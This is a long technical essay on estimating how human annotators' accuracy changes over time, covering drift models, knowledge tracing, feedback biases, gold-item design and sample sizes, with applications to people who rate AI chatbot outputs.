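The model can also accept hidden repeats. Simpson and colleagues suggest treating a rater's two answers to the same item as independent if the rater judged many other items in between. That may be reasonable for forgettable photographs, but a rater is more likely to remember a striking conversation with a chatbot.

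### What the volunteers in Galaxy Zoo Supernovae did

Simpson and colleagues applied the method to Galaxy Zoo Supernovae, in which volunteers look for exploding stars in images of the sky. The site turns each volunteer's answers to a few linked questions into a score of −1 ("very unlikely"), 1 ("possible") or 3 ("very likely").

The team plotted the confusion matrices of four volunteers who had each classified between 20,869 and 29,651 candidates. One changed mostly at the beginning and then only fluctuated. Another gave scores of 3 less and less often, both to real supernovae and to other objects, which looks more like a change in severity than in skill. A third's scores for objects that weren't supernovae changed sharply late on and then returned roughly to their earlier pattern. The fourth was stable, changed abruptly, and became stable again.

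These are more classifications per person than in almost any other study of drift, and the longer changes are unlikely to be luck. But the volunteers may not have changed. Simpson and colleagues note that a change in the information shown to volunteers could also explain the sustained changes, and that the earliest movements seem partly to reflect the model moving away from its starting assumption. A run of easy images could explain some of the smaller fluctuations. If new instructions had caused the sudden jumps, many volunteers' estimates should have jumped at about the same time, which a company could usefully check.

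The team also sorted the volunteers into five groups by how they used the scores. These included people who almost always answered "not a supernova", people who almost never did, and people who avoided the top score. Individuals moved between groups when their matrices changed. The group whose scoring best matched what the project's designers intended appeared last, after 26,558 classifications. This might mean some volunteers had learned the task, but Simpson and colleagues say changes to the site could also explain it.

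Simpson and colleagues report sustained drift in "many" volunteers but give no count. They tested accuracy only for the static version of their method, which clearly beat averaging and voting. Their results therefore don't show that tracking changes in volunteers' ability produced better labels.

The method needs a lot of overlapping data. For the accuracy test, the team selected volunteers who had classified at least 50 examples of each class, then kept the images that at least ten of them had seen. If only 6% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, a safety rater would need to judge about 830 answers to see 50 harmful ones. Fifty examples are a modest basis for estimating one row of the matrix if it is fixed, and a weaker one if it changes over time.

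*A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010) tracks annotators' changing accuracy without gold items. It uses a *particle filter*, which keeps many guesses at each annotator's current accuracy, shifts them slightly at random, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest label. The method then uses these weighted guesses to choose whom to ask next. It did better than asking everyone and taking a majority vote. But the method both tracked accuracy and asked for fewer labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from allowing accuracy to change.

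### Bayesian knowledge tracing

A random walk treats improvement and decline as equally likely. *Bayesian knowledge tracing*, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in the 1990s to follow students, assumes instead that people learn and never forget. At any moment, a person either knows how to do a task or doesn't. The model has four probabilities:

- *L*, that the person already knows how
- *T*, that someone who doesn't know learns how on this item
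- *S*, that someone who knows how slips and gets the item wrong
- *G*, that someone who doesn't know guesses right.

After a correct answer, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{knows} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S) + (1-L)G}.$$

The model then allows for the chance that the person has just learned:

$$L_{\text{new}} = P(\text{knows} \mid \text{answer}) + \bigl(1 - P(\text{knows} \mid \text{answer})\bigr)\,T.$$

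Suppose a new safety rater has a 30% chance of knowing how to apply a rule, so *L* = 0.3. Let *T* = 0.2, *S* = 0.1 and, because there are only two possible answers, *G* = 0.5. If the rater gets the first item right, the chance that they already knew the rule is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.5} = 0.44,$$

and adding the chance that they have just learned it brings *L* to 0.55. If they get the item wrong, *L* falls only slightly, from 0.30 to 0.26. Five correct answers in a row would take it past 0.95, the level at which Corbett and Anderson considered a student to have mastered a skill.

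The model's estimates depend heavily on its settings. Setting *T* to 0.2 amounts to assuming that a fifth of the people who don't yet know the rule learn it on each item. The estimated chance that the rater knows the rule would then be 95% after twelve items, even if nobody looked at the answers.

### Learning from an uncertain answer key

In *Blending Machine and Human Learning Processes*, Crowston, Østerlund and Lee adapted the model for volunteers who classify images. They wanted newcomers to do useful work while learning, so they planned to show them images that a machine had already labelled with high confidence. The machine might be wrong, so a volunteer who disagrees with it isn't necessarily mistaken.

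The adapted model adds *M*, the probability that the machine's label is correct. Someone who knows how to classify will agree with the machine if both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(\text{agrees} \mid \text{knows}) = M(1-S) + (1-M)S.$$

With the safety rater's settings and *M* = 0.8, agreeing with the machine raises *L* from 0.30 to 0.51, while agreeing with a perfect key would raise it to 0.55. Disagreeing with the machine still raises *L*, to 0.35, because the machine may have been wrong and the volunteer may have learned something in the meantime.

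The volunteer's answer also provides evidence about the image. In this example, even a beginner's agreement raises the chance that the machine's label is correct from 80% to 87%. As volunteers master the first few classes, the system would introduce more classes.

In a simulation with *L* = 0.3 and *T* = 0.2, volunteers who always agreed with the machine reached the 0.95 level after three or four images. Crowston and colleagues also tried slip and guess rates of 44% and 6.6% from earlier research on students and allowed occasional disagreement, which typically added one image. They note that these rates probably don't fit volunteers exactly. The paper proposes a design and an experiment to test it, so it doesn't show whether real volunteers learn this way.

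For people who rate AI outputs, knowledge tracing seems best suited to training on specific rules, each with its own value of *L*. If the developers reverse a rule, they can start a new *L* for the new version.

It is poorly suited to monitoring people who might get worse. With the settings above, evidence that a rater knows the rule keeps building up on average as long as they get more than about 63% of items right. Someone who fell from 90% to 70% would therefore usually look like they knew the rule but had been unlucky. Crowston and colleagues point out that forgetting could be added. This would require another probability, for losing a skill, and enough data from declining raters to estimate it.

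### Learning the pattern of change from examples

The methods so far assume in advance how a rater's ability changes, whether as a steady fade, a random walk or learning without forgetting. Tu and colleagues' attention model also assumes a pattern, a rise and fall, and uses it to estimate how many tasks suit each worker. Mou and colleagues instead trained a neural network to learn the pattern from examples, so that their system could decide when to pass an item to a person.

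It is a *recurrent network*, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary of the earlier items forward. For each image, it takes in the image, that summary, and whether the person's most recently checked answer was right. It produces a score for each possible label and another for passing the image on. The person gets the image if that last score is at least as high as the others. If training works perfectly, this happens whenever

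$$P_t(\text{person is right}) \ge P(\text{machine is right}).$$

The small *t* means that the person's reliability can depend on when they see the image.

### How much did CIFAR-10H annotators decline?

To get realistic patterns, Mou and colleagues examined the 2,571 crowd workers who labelled CIFAR-10H. Each worker sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as cat and truck, and answered ten attention checks. The workers were 94.9% accurate on average.

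For 18 workers, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first 100 photographs and the second 100. Nine of them had passed the attention checks. Other people remained accurate on the same photographs, so harder images don't explain the drops.

Luck doesn't explain most of them either. If everyone had been steadily 95% accurate, only one or two of the 2,571 should have had a drop that large, although the scores of less accurate workers vary more. Still, 18 people are 0.7% of the total. Mou and colleagues counted only declines, so we don't know how many people improved by as much. Because each worker labelled the photographs in a single session, the drops are evidence of lapses and tiredness rather than drift over months.

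The team chose three of the 18 annotators to simulate. Annotator 454 was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then became much worse. Annotator 1004 briefly fell to about 15% accuracy and then recovered. Annotator 54 improved at first, stayed almost perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Annotator 1004 passed nine of the ten attention checks, so a company relying on such checks could easily miss a period of very bad work.

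### How well the network followed them

The network needed far more data than these people had provided. In training, each simulated annotator gave nine million answers (45,000 images in each of 200 rounds), while each curve was based on 200 real answers.

The network and a much simpler system both beat a fixed estimate of reliability, and the accuracy of the two systems differed by less than 0.2 points for each annotator. The simpler system had no memory and used a separate rule for each of the 50 steps in a session. If raters follow a known pattern, a company may only need to know how far into the session they are to estimate their reliability.

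The same approach helped when the simulated person got worse at spotting hate speech, adding about 1.3 points whether the decline was steady or came after a brief warm-up. In a test on chest X-rays, the simulated radiologist's accuracy varied over the working day and week. The pattern came from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts needed more changes later in the day. When Mou and colleagues trained a separate system for each weekday, the network raised the average AUROC from 0.79 to 0.84. AUROC is the chance that an X-ray showing a condition gets a higher score than one without it. But the team had exaggerated the drift until the simulated radiologist's accuracy ranged from 50% to 100%, so a real hospital should expect a smaller gain.

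The network did worse when people departed from the pattern it had learned. When annotator 1004's accuracy was 15 points lower than usual for five steps, the gain during those steps fell from 2.2 to 0.7 points. Feedback on the person's answers helped more in these cases than when the person followed the usual curve, but it still added only 0.2 to 0.6 points.

A longer programme could cause bigger problems. Mou and colleagues trained the network on 50 steps and then continued to step 60. If annotator 54's accuracy was ten points lower than at step 50, the network did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored change. The simpler system, which kept using its rule for the last step, beat the system that ignored change in every case, by 0.2 to more than 9 points. A network trained on the first month of a rating programme might similarly make poor predictions for the sixth.

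### Which model suits which data?

| Model | What it assumes about change | Data it needs | Can ability fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | None | Gold items | Yes, but the estimate follows slowly |
| Window or discount | Old answers gradually matter less | About 100 recent gold items for a standard error of 4 points | Yes |
| Drifting confusion matrix | Random steps up or down | Several raters per item and many examples of each class | Yes |
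| Knowledge tracing | People learn and don't forget | An answer key, which may contain errors, and settings that fit the raters | No |
| Recurrent network | The future resembles the training examples | Many sequences of answers that somebody has checked | Yes, if the examples include declines |

A discount is probably the best starting point for a company that already uses gold items. It is easy to check, and none of these studies shows that a more complicated model would do better with the amount of data a typical rater provides. The drifting confusion matrix makes more sense where gold items are scarce but many people judge the same items. However, the scoring can become circular if those people's votes are used to determine who is right.

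None of the models in the table can reliably separate a change in raters from a change in items. Suppose several raters answer questions with two possible answers, there is no answer key, and the raters' errors are independent. If each rater is 90% accurate, any two of them will agree on 82% of items. If accuracy falls to 80%, they will agree on 68%, whether the raters have become careless or all the questions have become harder.

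If only some items become harder, mistakes will cluster on those items. A model with a difficulty term for each item could account for this, but the models in the table don't have one. The coral study's shared learning curve and Uto's model of changing severity both adjust for the items, and both studies presented the items in random order. A discounted average over gold items shows how the rater has changed only if the items stay equally difficult.

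A change in one rater is much easier to detect than a shared change, because that rater's answers will start to differ from other people's on the same items. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), which analyses two reviewers' scores of an AI agent over several months, acknowledges that a drift common to both would look exactly like a change in the agent. The analysis therefore has to assume that no such drift occurred.

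The same paper shows why one number per rater may not be enough, even if that number can change. A reviewer could be stricter than a colleague on questions of degree, such as whether a pause was too long, but more lenient about reporting serious faults. The reviewers hardly differed in severity on questions about whether something had happened, such as a video freezing. To follow each rater on five kinds of question with a discount of 0.98, a company would need about 100 recent gold items of each kind, or 500 per rater.

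## How does feedback bias the measurement of ability?

Feedback can make raters better, but it can also raise or lower their scores when their ability hasn't changed. Raters who see the right answers may remember them, or learn which answer is most common. Raters scored by their agreement with other raters help set the standard that the company judges them by. If the company uses the scores to decide which raters to retrain or give harder work, the next scores may not be comparable with the last. In a model that tracks ability over time, any of these effects could look like a change in the rater.

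### Does feedback make people more accurate?

Feedback seems to help more when it explains the answer. In *The role of automated feedback in training and retaining biological recorders*, Van der Wal, Sharma and colleagues (2016) asked 48 biology students to identify bumblebees in 20 photographs. After each photograph, 21 students saw only the name of the right species. The other 27 also got an automatic explanation of how that species differed from the one they had chosen. By the end of the 45-minute session, the students who got explanations were almost 20 percentage points more accurate.

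Some bumblebees are harder to identify than others, so the team adjusted for how often users of BeeWatch, a public bumblebee-recording site, identified each species correctly. After this adjustment, the students who saw only the right answers had not improved overall, although they did get better at identifying most species that came up more than once.

In a longer trial, 74 students got five sets of ten photographs, about a week apart. By the last set, the students who got explanations were 12 points ahead of those who saw only the answers, though this result was less certain (*p* = 0.07). Some of the learning probably lasted from one week to the next. But 58% of the students who got explanations and 72% of the others stopped early, leaving about 26. Van der Wal and colleagues found no sign that the weakest or strongest students were more likely to leave.

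Help that stays on the screen can improve accuracy even more, but it doesn't necessarily make people more skilled. In *Just-in-Time Training Improves Accuracy of Citizen Scientist Wildlife Identifications* (Katrak-Adefowora, 2020), volunteers identified animals in photographs from a university campus in Los Angeles. They were randomly assigned either a plain list of species or a list with example pictures, descriptions and a tool for narrowing down the options. Volunteers with no background in biology were right 51.8% of the time without this help and 81.9% with it, a difference of 1.44 in log-odds. This is about two and a half times the largest estimate of the coral workers' gain. The difference was much smaller for professional biologists, who were right 77.6% of the time without the help and 85.1% with it.

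Only 23 volunteers had no background in biology, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They also had the help in front of them during the scored task, so their scores show how well they did with a guide and may not predict how they would do without one. If a company added a guide to its rating screen halfway through a programme, its raters' scores might rise immediately. The labels would be better, but the company would have to hide the guide on some items to find out whether the raters had learned anything.

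Examination markers rarely get immediate feedback, which Attali (2020), in *Effect of Immediate Elaborated Feedback on Rater Accuracy*, attributes to the effort of producing it. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, studied less direct feedback to markers of an essay from California's Golden State Examination. They estimated the markers' severity in five successive periods and gave feedback to the leader of each table, who interpreted it and reported to the markers. The markers drifted towards the average severity, but the planned comparison with a control group failed, so the study can't show that feedback caused this.

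The markers may have grown more alike just by working together, and some of the movement could be luck, as with the mammogram readers whose first results were extreme. If luck were the only cause, other markers would have the extreme estimates in later periods and the overall spread would stay the same, so comparing the spread across periods would help to test this. Even if the markers did converge, they could have converged on a standard that was too harsh.

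### Remembering the answers

Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, a patent application about crowd work, describes an extreme case. A worker who has learned the answers to all the gold items can answer those correctly and everything else at random, and still look perfect.

Honest raters can remember answers too. Suppose a company has 100 gold items, gives each rater ten of them a day at random, and shows the right answer after each. One rater is 75% accurate on anything new. After 20 working days, about 87% of the gold items this rater gets will be repeats. If the rater remembers the answers to half of the repeats, their score on gold items will be

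$$0.43 \times 100\% + 0.57 \times 75\% \approx 86\%.$$

That is a gain of about 0.7 in log-odds, more than the coral workers achieved, but the rater is still only 75% accurate on real work.

Raters who remember answers to gold items gradually score higher, which looks much like learning. Feedback makes this effect stronger because it shows them the correct answers. Without feedback, a rater who remembers a gold item will tend to repeat their own earlier answer, whether or not it was right.

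The company could detect this by comparing the rater's score on repeated gold items with their score on new ones. In the example, the rater gets about 88% of the repeats right but only 75% of the new items. *Crowdsourcing Skin Demarcations of Chronic Graft-Versus-Host Disease in Patient Photographs* took a similar precaution in a study where 291 people outlined diseased skin. Its comparison of people who got a lot of feedback with people who got little used only 79 photographs whose answers none of the participants had seen.

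### Learning which answer to expect

Raters can also exploit an answer key by learning how common each answer is, without remembering any items. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010) tested this in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* with Mechanical Turk workers who judged search results from an online shop. The workers labelled each result as matching the search, not matching it, off topic or spam.

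Workers started with 20 training items, then got five more with every 20 results they judged. If they got one wrong, they saw the right answer and why it was right. The team randomly assigned workers to five versions of the job, which differed only in the mix of answers among the training items. In all five versions, about 83% of the results that counted towards the workers' accuracy were "not matching".

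| Training items that were "not matching" | Workers' average accuracy | Accuracy on "not matching" results |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 70.4% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 77.4% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| 84% | 79.0% | 82.8% |

Workers were ten percentage points more accurate when the training items had nearly the same mix as the job than when hardly any training items were "not matching". Accuracy on the other results was about 61–62% in both the top and bottom rows, based on a rough calculation from the averages, so nearly all the difference came from the "not matching" results. Le and colleagues suggest that workers notice when one answer is common and lean towards it. Only 17 to 37 workers passed the training in each version, so the differences between neighbouring rows could be due to chance.

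Overall accuracy was a poor measure of skill here, since someone who always answered "not matching" would have scored 83%, above the average in every row. It was also a poor guide to the quality of the final labels. The majority vote was right on 87.7% of results when 47% of the training items were "not matching", but on only 85% when 84% were, presumably because the workers made more of the same mistakes.

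Workers may also bring expectations from earlier jobs. In previous runs of this task, about 80% of items were "matching". Le and colleagues knew that returning workers might have learned this, so they made most results "not matching" and used training items that had never appeared on a crowdsourcing platform.

### A change in threshold that looks like a change in skill

Experiments with medical images suggest that feedback can change how readily people report something without making them better at recognising it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, experts and novices looked for blast cells, immature blood cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. Both groups adjusted their threshold to how common the cells were, but only when they got feedback. In the main experiment, feedback did not improve their ability to tell blast cells from other cells.

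The study measured that ability with *d′* (pronounced "d prime"), which is designed to stay the same when only the threshold moves:

$$d' = z(\text{share of targets caught}) - z(\text{share of other items flagged}).$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1.

Suppose a safety rater gets feedback on gold items, only 20% of which are harmful, and becomes more reluctant to flag anything.

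| | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers caught | 84% | 69% |
| Acceptable answers flagged | 16% | 7% |
| *d′* | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy if 20% of answers are harmful | 84% | 88% |
| Accuracy if 50% of answers are harmful | 84% | 81% |

The rater seems to have improved when tested on a gold set with few harmful answers, but seems to have declined when tested on one where half the answers are harmful. A company can see what changed by scoring harmful and acceptable answers separately. It may still care about the change, because the rater now misses almost twice as many harmful answers.

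Feedback can keep biasing raters' answers after it ends. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people took part in an online experiment, sorting pictures of skin into melanomas and harmless moles in blocks of 80. When they got feedback, they missed more melanomas if only 20% of the pictures were melanomas than if half were. They were also still more reluctant to report melanomas in the next block. Blocks without feedback had no significant effect on the block that followed. If a company tests its raters straight after training, their scores may therefore reflect the mix of answers in the training.

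The emphasis of the feedback matters too. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a mammogram experiment in which cancers were rare and the feedback exaggerated how many cancers participants had missed. The participants overcorrected and reported too many cancers.

### When raters set their own standard

Many companies have too few gold items and score raters by how often they agree with the majority. This is circular because each rater's own vote helps decide the majority.

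Suppose three raters answer questions with two possible answers. Each is 70% accurate, and their errors are independent. They all give the same answer on 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 37% of items. On the other 63%, two of the three are in the majority. A rater therefore agrees with the majority on

$$0.37 + 0.63 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 79\%$$

of items, nine points more than their accuracy.

Suppose all three raters adopt the same rule, which gives the wrong answer on a tenth of items. They might have misread the guidelines or persuaded each other that the rule was right. They would then agree completely on those items and as often as before on the rest.

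| | Accuracy of each rater | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 79% |
| After they adopt the wrong rule | 63% | 81% |
| If they had all improved independently instead | 80% | 84% |

Agreement rises in both cases, although the raters have got worse in one of them. In the other, they have really improved by ten points, but agreement rises by only five.

More raters would solve only part of the problem. If fifteen independent raters were each 70% accurate, each would agree with the majority on about 71% of items, so counting a rater's own vote in the majority would barely inflate their measured accuracy. But if all fifteen adopted the wrong rule, their agreement with the majority would still rise to 74%, while their accuracy would fall to 63%.

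The bias can also work against the best rater, as it did against rater C in the opening example. If only two of the three raters adopt the wrong rule, the third stays at 70% accuracy but agrees with the majority on 74% of items, compared with 81% for the other two.

The company could not detect this from the panel's own votes. It needs expert answers for a random sample of the items, or votes from people who have had no contact with the panel. Hata and colleagues used both checks on their Mechanical Turk data.

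Gold items can also introduce circularity. Google's patent application proposes to reduce the need for experts by turning ordinary work items into new gold items when several workers agree on the answer. In one version, an item can qualify once about three workers have answered it and all agree. The system also considers those workers' past accuracy.

Ignoring that last step, three independent workers at 70% accuracy would give about 7% of the new gold items a wrong answer. If the workers shared the wrong rule from the example, this would rise to 29%, and to 40% if five unanimous answers were required. Five independent workers seldom all agree, but workers who share the rule always agree on the items it gets wrong, so those items make up a larger share of the gold set. Google also proposes removing gold items on which later workers disagree too much, but this would help only if those workers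 hadn't picked up the same rule.

### How Gravity Spy scores its volunteers

The citizen science project Gravity Spy has a scoring loop of this kind. Its volunteers look at pictures of "glitches" (bursts of noise in the LIGO gravitational-wave detectors) and sort them by shape. *Gravity Spy* (Zevin, Coughlin and colleagues, 2016) describes how the system handles each picture.

1. An image-recognition algorithm estimates how likely the glitch is to belong to each class.
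2. Volunteers label the picture. The system combines their labels, taking account of each volunteer's record, and averages the result with the algorithm's estimate.
3. When the probability of one class passes a threshold, the system retires the picture and treats that class as the true answer.
4. The system then updates the record of everyone who labelled the picture, according to whether they gave that answer.
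5. The picture joins the algorithm's training data.

The record is a confusion matrix. Pictures that experts have labelled count towards it, and so do retired pictures.

Suppose a volunteer correctly disagrees with the algorithm and most of the other volunteers. If the picture retires with the wrong label, the system records the volunteer's answer as a mistake and may give their vote less weight on similar pictures later. The algorithm also learns from the wrong label, which makes it more likely to repeat the error.

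Expert labels reduce this bias, but they make up a smaller share of a volunteer's record over time. About 40% of the pictures shown to beginners have expert labels, and this share falls as beginners classify those pictures correctly. If a volunteer has labelled 100 of these pictures and 900 others that have since been retired, 90% of their record depends on answers decided by the volunteers and the algorithm. Independent evidence therefore makes up the smallest share of the record for the volunteers the system rates as most reliable.

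The project has run into one form of this problem. A later paper, *Gravity Spy* (Zevin, Jackson and colleagues, 2023), reports that the team originally planned to promote volunteers partly for matching the algorithm's most confident labels. This worked poorly because the algorithm was sometimes confident and wrong, so promotion now depends on the expert-labelled pictures. The team also thinks some of the algorithm's training labels are probably wrong. Adding retired pictures to the training data is not yet fully automatic, which should at least slow the spread of mistakes.

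The same paper reports a randomised test of Gravity Spy's training, in which some volunteers started with a few classes and unlocked more as they improved, while others saw every class from the beginning. Volunteers who unlocked classes in stages were more accurate on the expert-labelled pictures and matched the final consensus more often. The expert-labelled pictures are the better evidence, because these volunteers also labelled significantly more pictures and so probably had more influence on the consensus.

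### Retraining the lowest scorers

A company that retrains its lowest scorers will usually see them improve, even if the retraining is useless. Suppose 1,000 raters are all exactly 75% accurate, and the company tests each of them on 20 gold items. By chance, about 102 will get 12 or fewer right, and those raters will average 57%. If the company retrains them to no effect and tests them on 20 new items, they should average 75%, because that was their accuracy all along. The retraining will seem to have added 18 percentage points.

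This is *regression to the mean*, the same effect that Donoghue and Sgammato found when examination boards choose old papers by their original scores. The effect is smaller when raters differ in their true accuracy, but it doesn't go away. If half the raters are 65% accurate and half are 85% accurate, nearly everyone who gets 12 or fewer right will come from the less accurate half. Their average score will still rise from about 55% to 65% without their learning anything.

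To measure the effect of retraining, a programme can retrain a random half of the low scorers. If the other half rises from 57% to 75% and the retrained half rises from 57% to 79%, retraining accounts for four points of the 22-point rise.

Regression to the mean may have affected one of the bumblebee results. Van der Wal and colleagues turned their explanations into a training tool on the BeeWatch site, which 338 volunteers used. Some already identified nine or more of the first ten photographs correctly, and few of them went any further. When the team left out people who did better than expected, the remaining volunteers improved until they were about as accurate as the average BeeWatch user. Leaving out the best performers makes sense for a tool aimed at beginners, but if the team chose them by their first few photographs, the remaining group would include some people who had merely started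 badly, and part of their improvement would be luck. The two trials with students don't have this problem, because they randomly assigned students to receive the explanations.

### Harder work for the best raters

High scorers tend to fall back for the same reason. Of the 1,000 raters above, about 91 would get at least 18 of the first 20 items right. This group would average 92% on those items and 75% on the next 20. A manager might wrongly conclude that success had made them careless.

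Many programmes also give their best raters harder items, which lowers their scores further. Suppose a rater has an ability of 1.39 and works on items of difficulty 0, so they get 80% right. They improve by 0.57, as much as the coral workers may have done, and would now get 88% of those items right. But the programme now gives them items of difficulty 1, and they get only 72% right. A colleague who never improved and stayed on the easy items would still get 80% right and look like the better rater.

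*Shifting Forms of Engagement* (Jackson, Østerlund and colleagues, 2020) analysed almost 592,000 answers that Gravity Spy volunteers gave to expert-labelled pictures of glitches. The volunteers' average accuracy declined slightly over their first 200 of these pictures, partly because the project promotes successful volunteers to levels with harder glitches and more classes to choose from.

Accuracy on individual classes shows a different pattern. Volunteers recognised the easy "blip" almost every time from the start. They got 47% of "wandering lines" right on their first attempt and 66% after ten, a gain of about 0.8 in log-odds, though some of this may be due to selection, as in the Snapshot Serengeti figures.

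Raters may not know that their work has become harder. Google's application also suggests sending harder tasks to the most accurate workers, and says the levels can be hidden from them. A rater who sees their score fall after a hidden promotion may well conclude that they are getting worse and start to second-guess good judgments.

If a company retrains its lowest-scoring raters and promotes its highest without giving them any items in common, their scores will move towards each other. The company may then believe that its feedback has made the raters more alike when nobody has changed. To check whether promoted raters have really declined, it can give all raters some of the same items and compare their scores on those.

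## How should ability be re-estimated during a long programme?

A company can avoid most of the biases that feedback creates by measuring raters on items it never uses to teach them, and by choosing who gets those items without looking at earlier scores. Many of the programmes described so far do some of what is in this table, but none does all of it.

| Part of the design | What could go wrong without it |
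|---|---|
| Separate pools of items for teaching (with feedback) and measuring (without) | Raters remember the answers and seem to improve |
| Fresh measuring items, retired after use | Raters recognise the test or tell each other about it |
| Correct answers from people outside the rated group | Shared mistakes count as correct answers |
| Anchor items that stay the same across periods | Harder work looks like falling ability |
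| Hidden repeats after long gaps | Changes go unnoticed where there is no answer key |
| Random assignment of measuring items, whatever a rater's score | High and low scorers take tests that aren't comparable |
| No feedback for a random group | The company credits feedback with gains that came from practice |

### Keeping teaching and measuring apart

Companies often use gold items to measure raters and, by giving feedback, to train them. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes both uses. But once a rater has seen the right answer to an item, that item no longer shows what the rater would do unaided, so the company should move it to the teaching pool.

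Raters can spoil the items used to measure them even without feedback. The survey warns that workers can jointly identify gold items if a large batch contains only a few. *SemStyle* (2018), which used the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower to evaluate image captions, reports that the platform never gave a worker the same gold item twice, so the number of gold items limited how much each worker could do. To raise the limit, the researchers followed the platform's advice and added gold items on which all three annotators had agreed. Some of the gold answers therefore came from the same group of workers they were used to test.

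A company can also create measuring items after raters have done the work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) mentions that experts can check selected answers after workers give them. If the company picks finished items at random, raters can't recognise them as tests, and the items reflect the current version of the model. The experts should label these items without seeing the rater's answer, which might influence their own.

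If experts answer 5% of two-way questions wrongly, independently of the raters' errors, a rise in rater accuracy from 70% to 82% will look like a rise from 68% to 79%. Steady errors in the answer key make a real change look smaller but don't create a false one. If the experts' standards drift, however, raters could appear to change when they haven't, so experts should occasionally relabel old items, as examination markers do.

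### Why low scorers shouldn't get extra measuring items

Testing raters more often when their accuracy is in doubt distorts the average score. Suppose every rater is 75% accurate and answers 20 measuring items. Those who get 14 or fewer right answer another 20, and the company scores each rater over all the items they answered, then averages the scores. The average will be about 77%, because the extra items tend to raise the unlucky scores towards 75%, while the lucky scores stay too high.

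If the high scorers get the extra items instead, the average will be about 73%. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that averages tend to be too low when good early results lead to more data collection.

A company can still investigate a rater it is worried about, but it should leave the extra items out of its averages. It should also choose hidden repeats at random, because choosing old work by its first score can make raters seem to have drifted when they haven't, as Donoghue and Sgammato showed for examination papers.

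### Using anchor items without showing them twice

Retiring items makes periods harder to compare, because April's items may be more difficult than January's. Anchor items, which appear in both periods, solve this problem, but a rater may remember them. The company can avoid this by making two blocks of anchor items, giving each block to a random half of the raters, and swapping the blocks in the next period.

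| | January | April | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the raters | Block A: 80% | Block B: 74% | −6 points |
| Second half of the raters | Block B: 70% | Block A: 84% | +14 points |

In this example, block B is ten points harder than block A, and everyone has improved by four points. Neither half's change in score equals the four-point improvement, but the average of the two changes does, and nobody sees an item twice.

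The raters must not discuss the items between January and April. As the model changes, the anchors may become recognisable, as the gold items did in OpenAI's 2019 project, so the company should also measure raters on current items.

### How many items does it take?

The number of measuring items depends mainly on the size of the change a company wants to detect. Suppose it compares a rater's accuracy in two periods, $p_1$ and $p_2$. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real change and a 5% chance of a false alarm. In each period, it needs about

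$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

items. A rise from 70% to 82% takes about 195 items per period, and a rise from 70% to 74% takes about 1,970.

Now suppose the company has 200 raters and gives each of them 20 measuring items a week, for a total of 4,000 answers.

| Change in accuracy | Time per period to detect it in the group average | Time per period to detect it in one rater |
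|---|---|---|
| 70% to 82% | Less than a week | About ten weeks |
| 70% to 74% | About half a week | Nearly two years |

To measure a change in one rater, the company needs ten weeks of data before the change and ten weeks after it. If the rater improves gradually over those twenty weeks, the average for the first ten weeks will include some of the improvement and the average for the last ten will miss some of it, so the measured change will be too small.

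The group figures assume that the 4,000 answers cover many different items. If all 200 raters judge the same 20 items, an easy set can raise everyone's score. If accuracy varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average for 20 items will typically be off by about 3.4 points, however many people judge them. Swapping blocks of anchor items removes this error.

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* cites a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold items for each worker should be the square root of the number of labels they provide. Someone who provides 10,000 labels would need 100 gold items. That may be enough for one estimate of their quality, but it is only about a quarter of the 390 needed to detect a 12-point change between two periods.

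### Estimating one rater with help from the others

A company can't wait twenty weeks to find out whether a rater has changed, but it can learn from the other 199. A *hierarchical model* estimates each rater's change and the distribution of changes across the group at the same time. In a simple version,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \text{ability}_r + \text{change}_r \times t - \text{difficulty}_i,$$

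where *t* is 0 in the first period and 1 in the second. The model assumes that the raters' changes follow a bell curve, and estimates its centre and width from everyone's data.

Its estimate for one rater is a compromise between that rater's own results and the group average. In percentage points, it is roughly

$$\text{group change} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2} \times (\text{rater's observed change} - \text{group change}),$$

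where τ is the standard deviation of the raters' true changes and σ is the typical error in one rater's observed change.

Suppose the company compares two four-week periods, so it has 80 answers per rater in each. For accuracies around 70% to 82%, σ is about 6.7 points. If the observed changes have a standard deviation of 8.4 points, luck explains most of it, and the rest implies that τ is about 5. The fraction in the formula is then about 0.36. If the group gained 6 points on average and one rater appears to have gained 18, the model's estimate for that rater is

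$$6 + 0.36 \times (18 - 6) \approx 10 \text{ points}.$$

The typical error falls from 6.7 points to 4.0. Without the other raters' data, the company would need about eleven weeks per period to get the error that low.

However, the model pulls estimates for unusual raters towards the average. If one rater's true accuracy falls by 12 points while the group gains 6, the model's estimate for that rater will, on average, hardly change. This is a serious problem if the company is looking for people who have become careless. The company could use the model's estimates for voting weights and give anyone whose raw score falls sharply a separate set of new items.

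The group average is also a poor guide if the group contains distinct subgroups. If new recruits are improving and veterans are not, the model should estimate a separate average for each.

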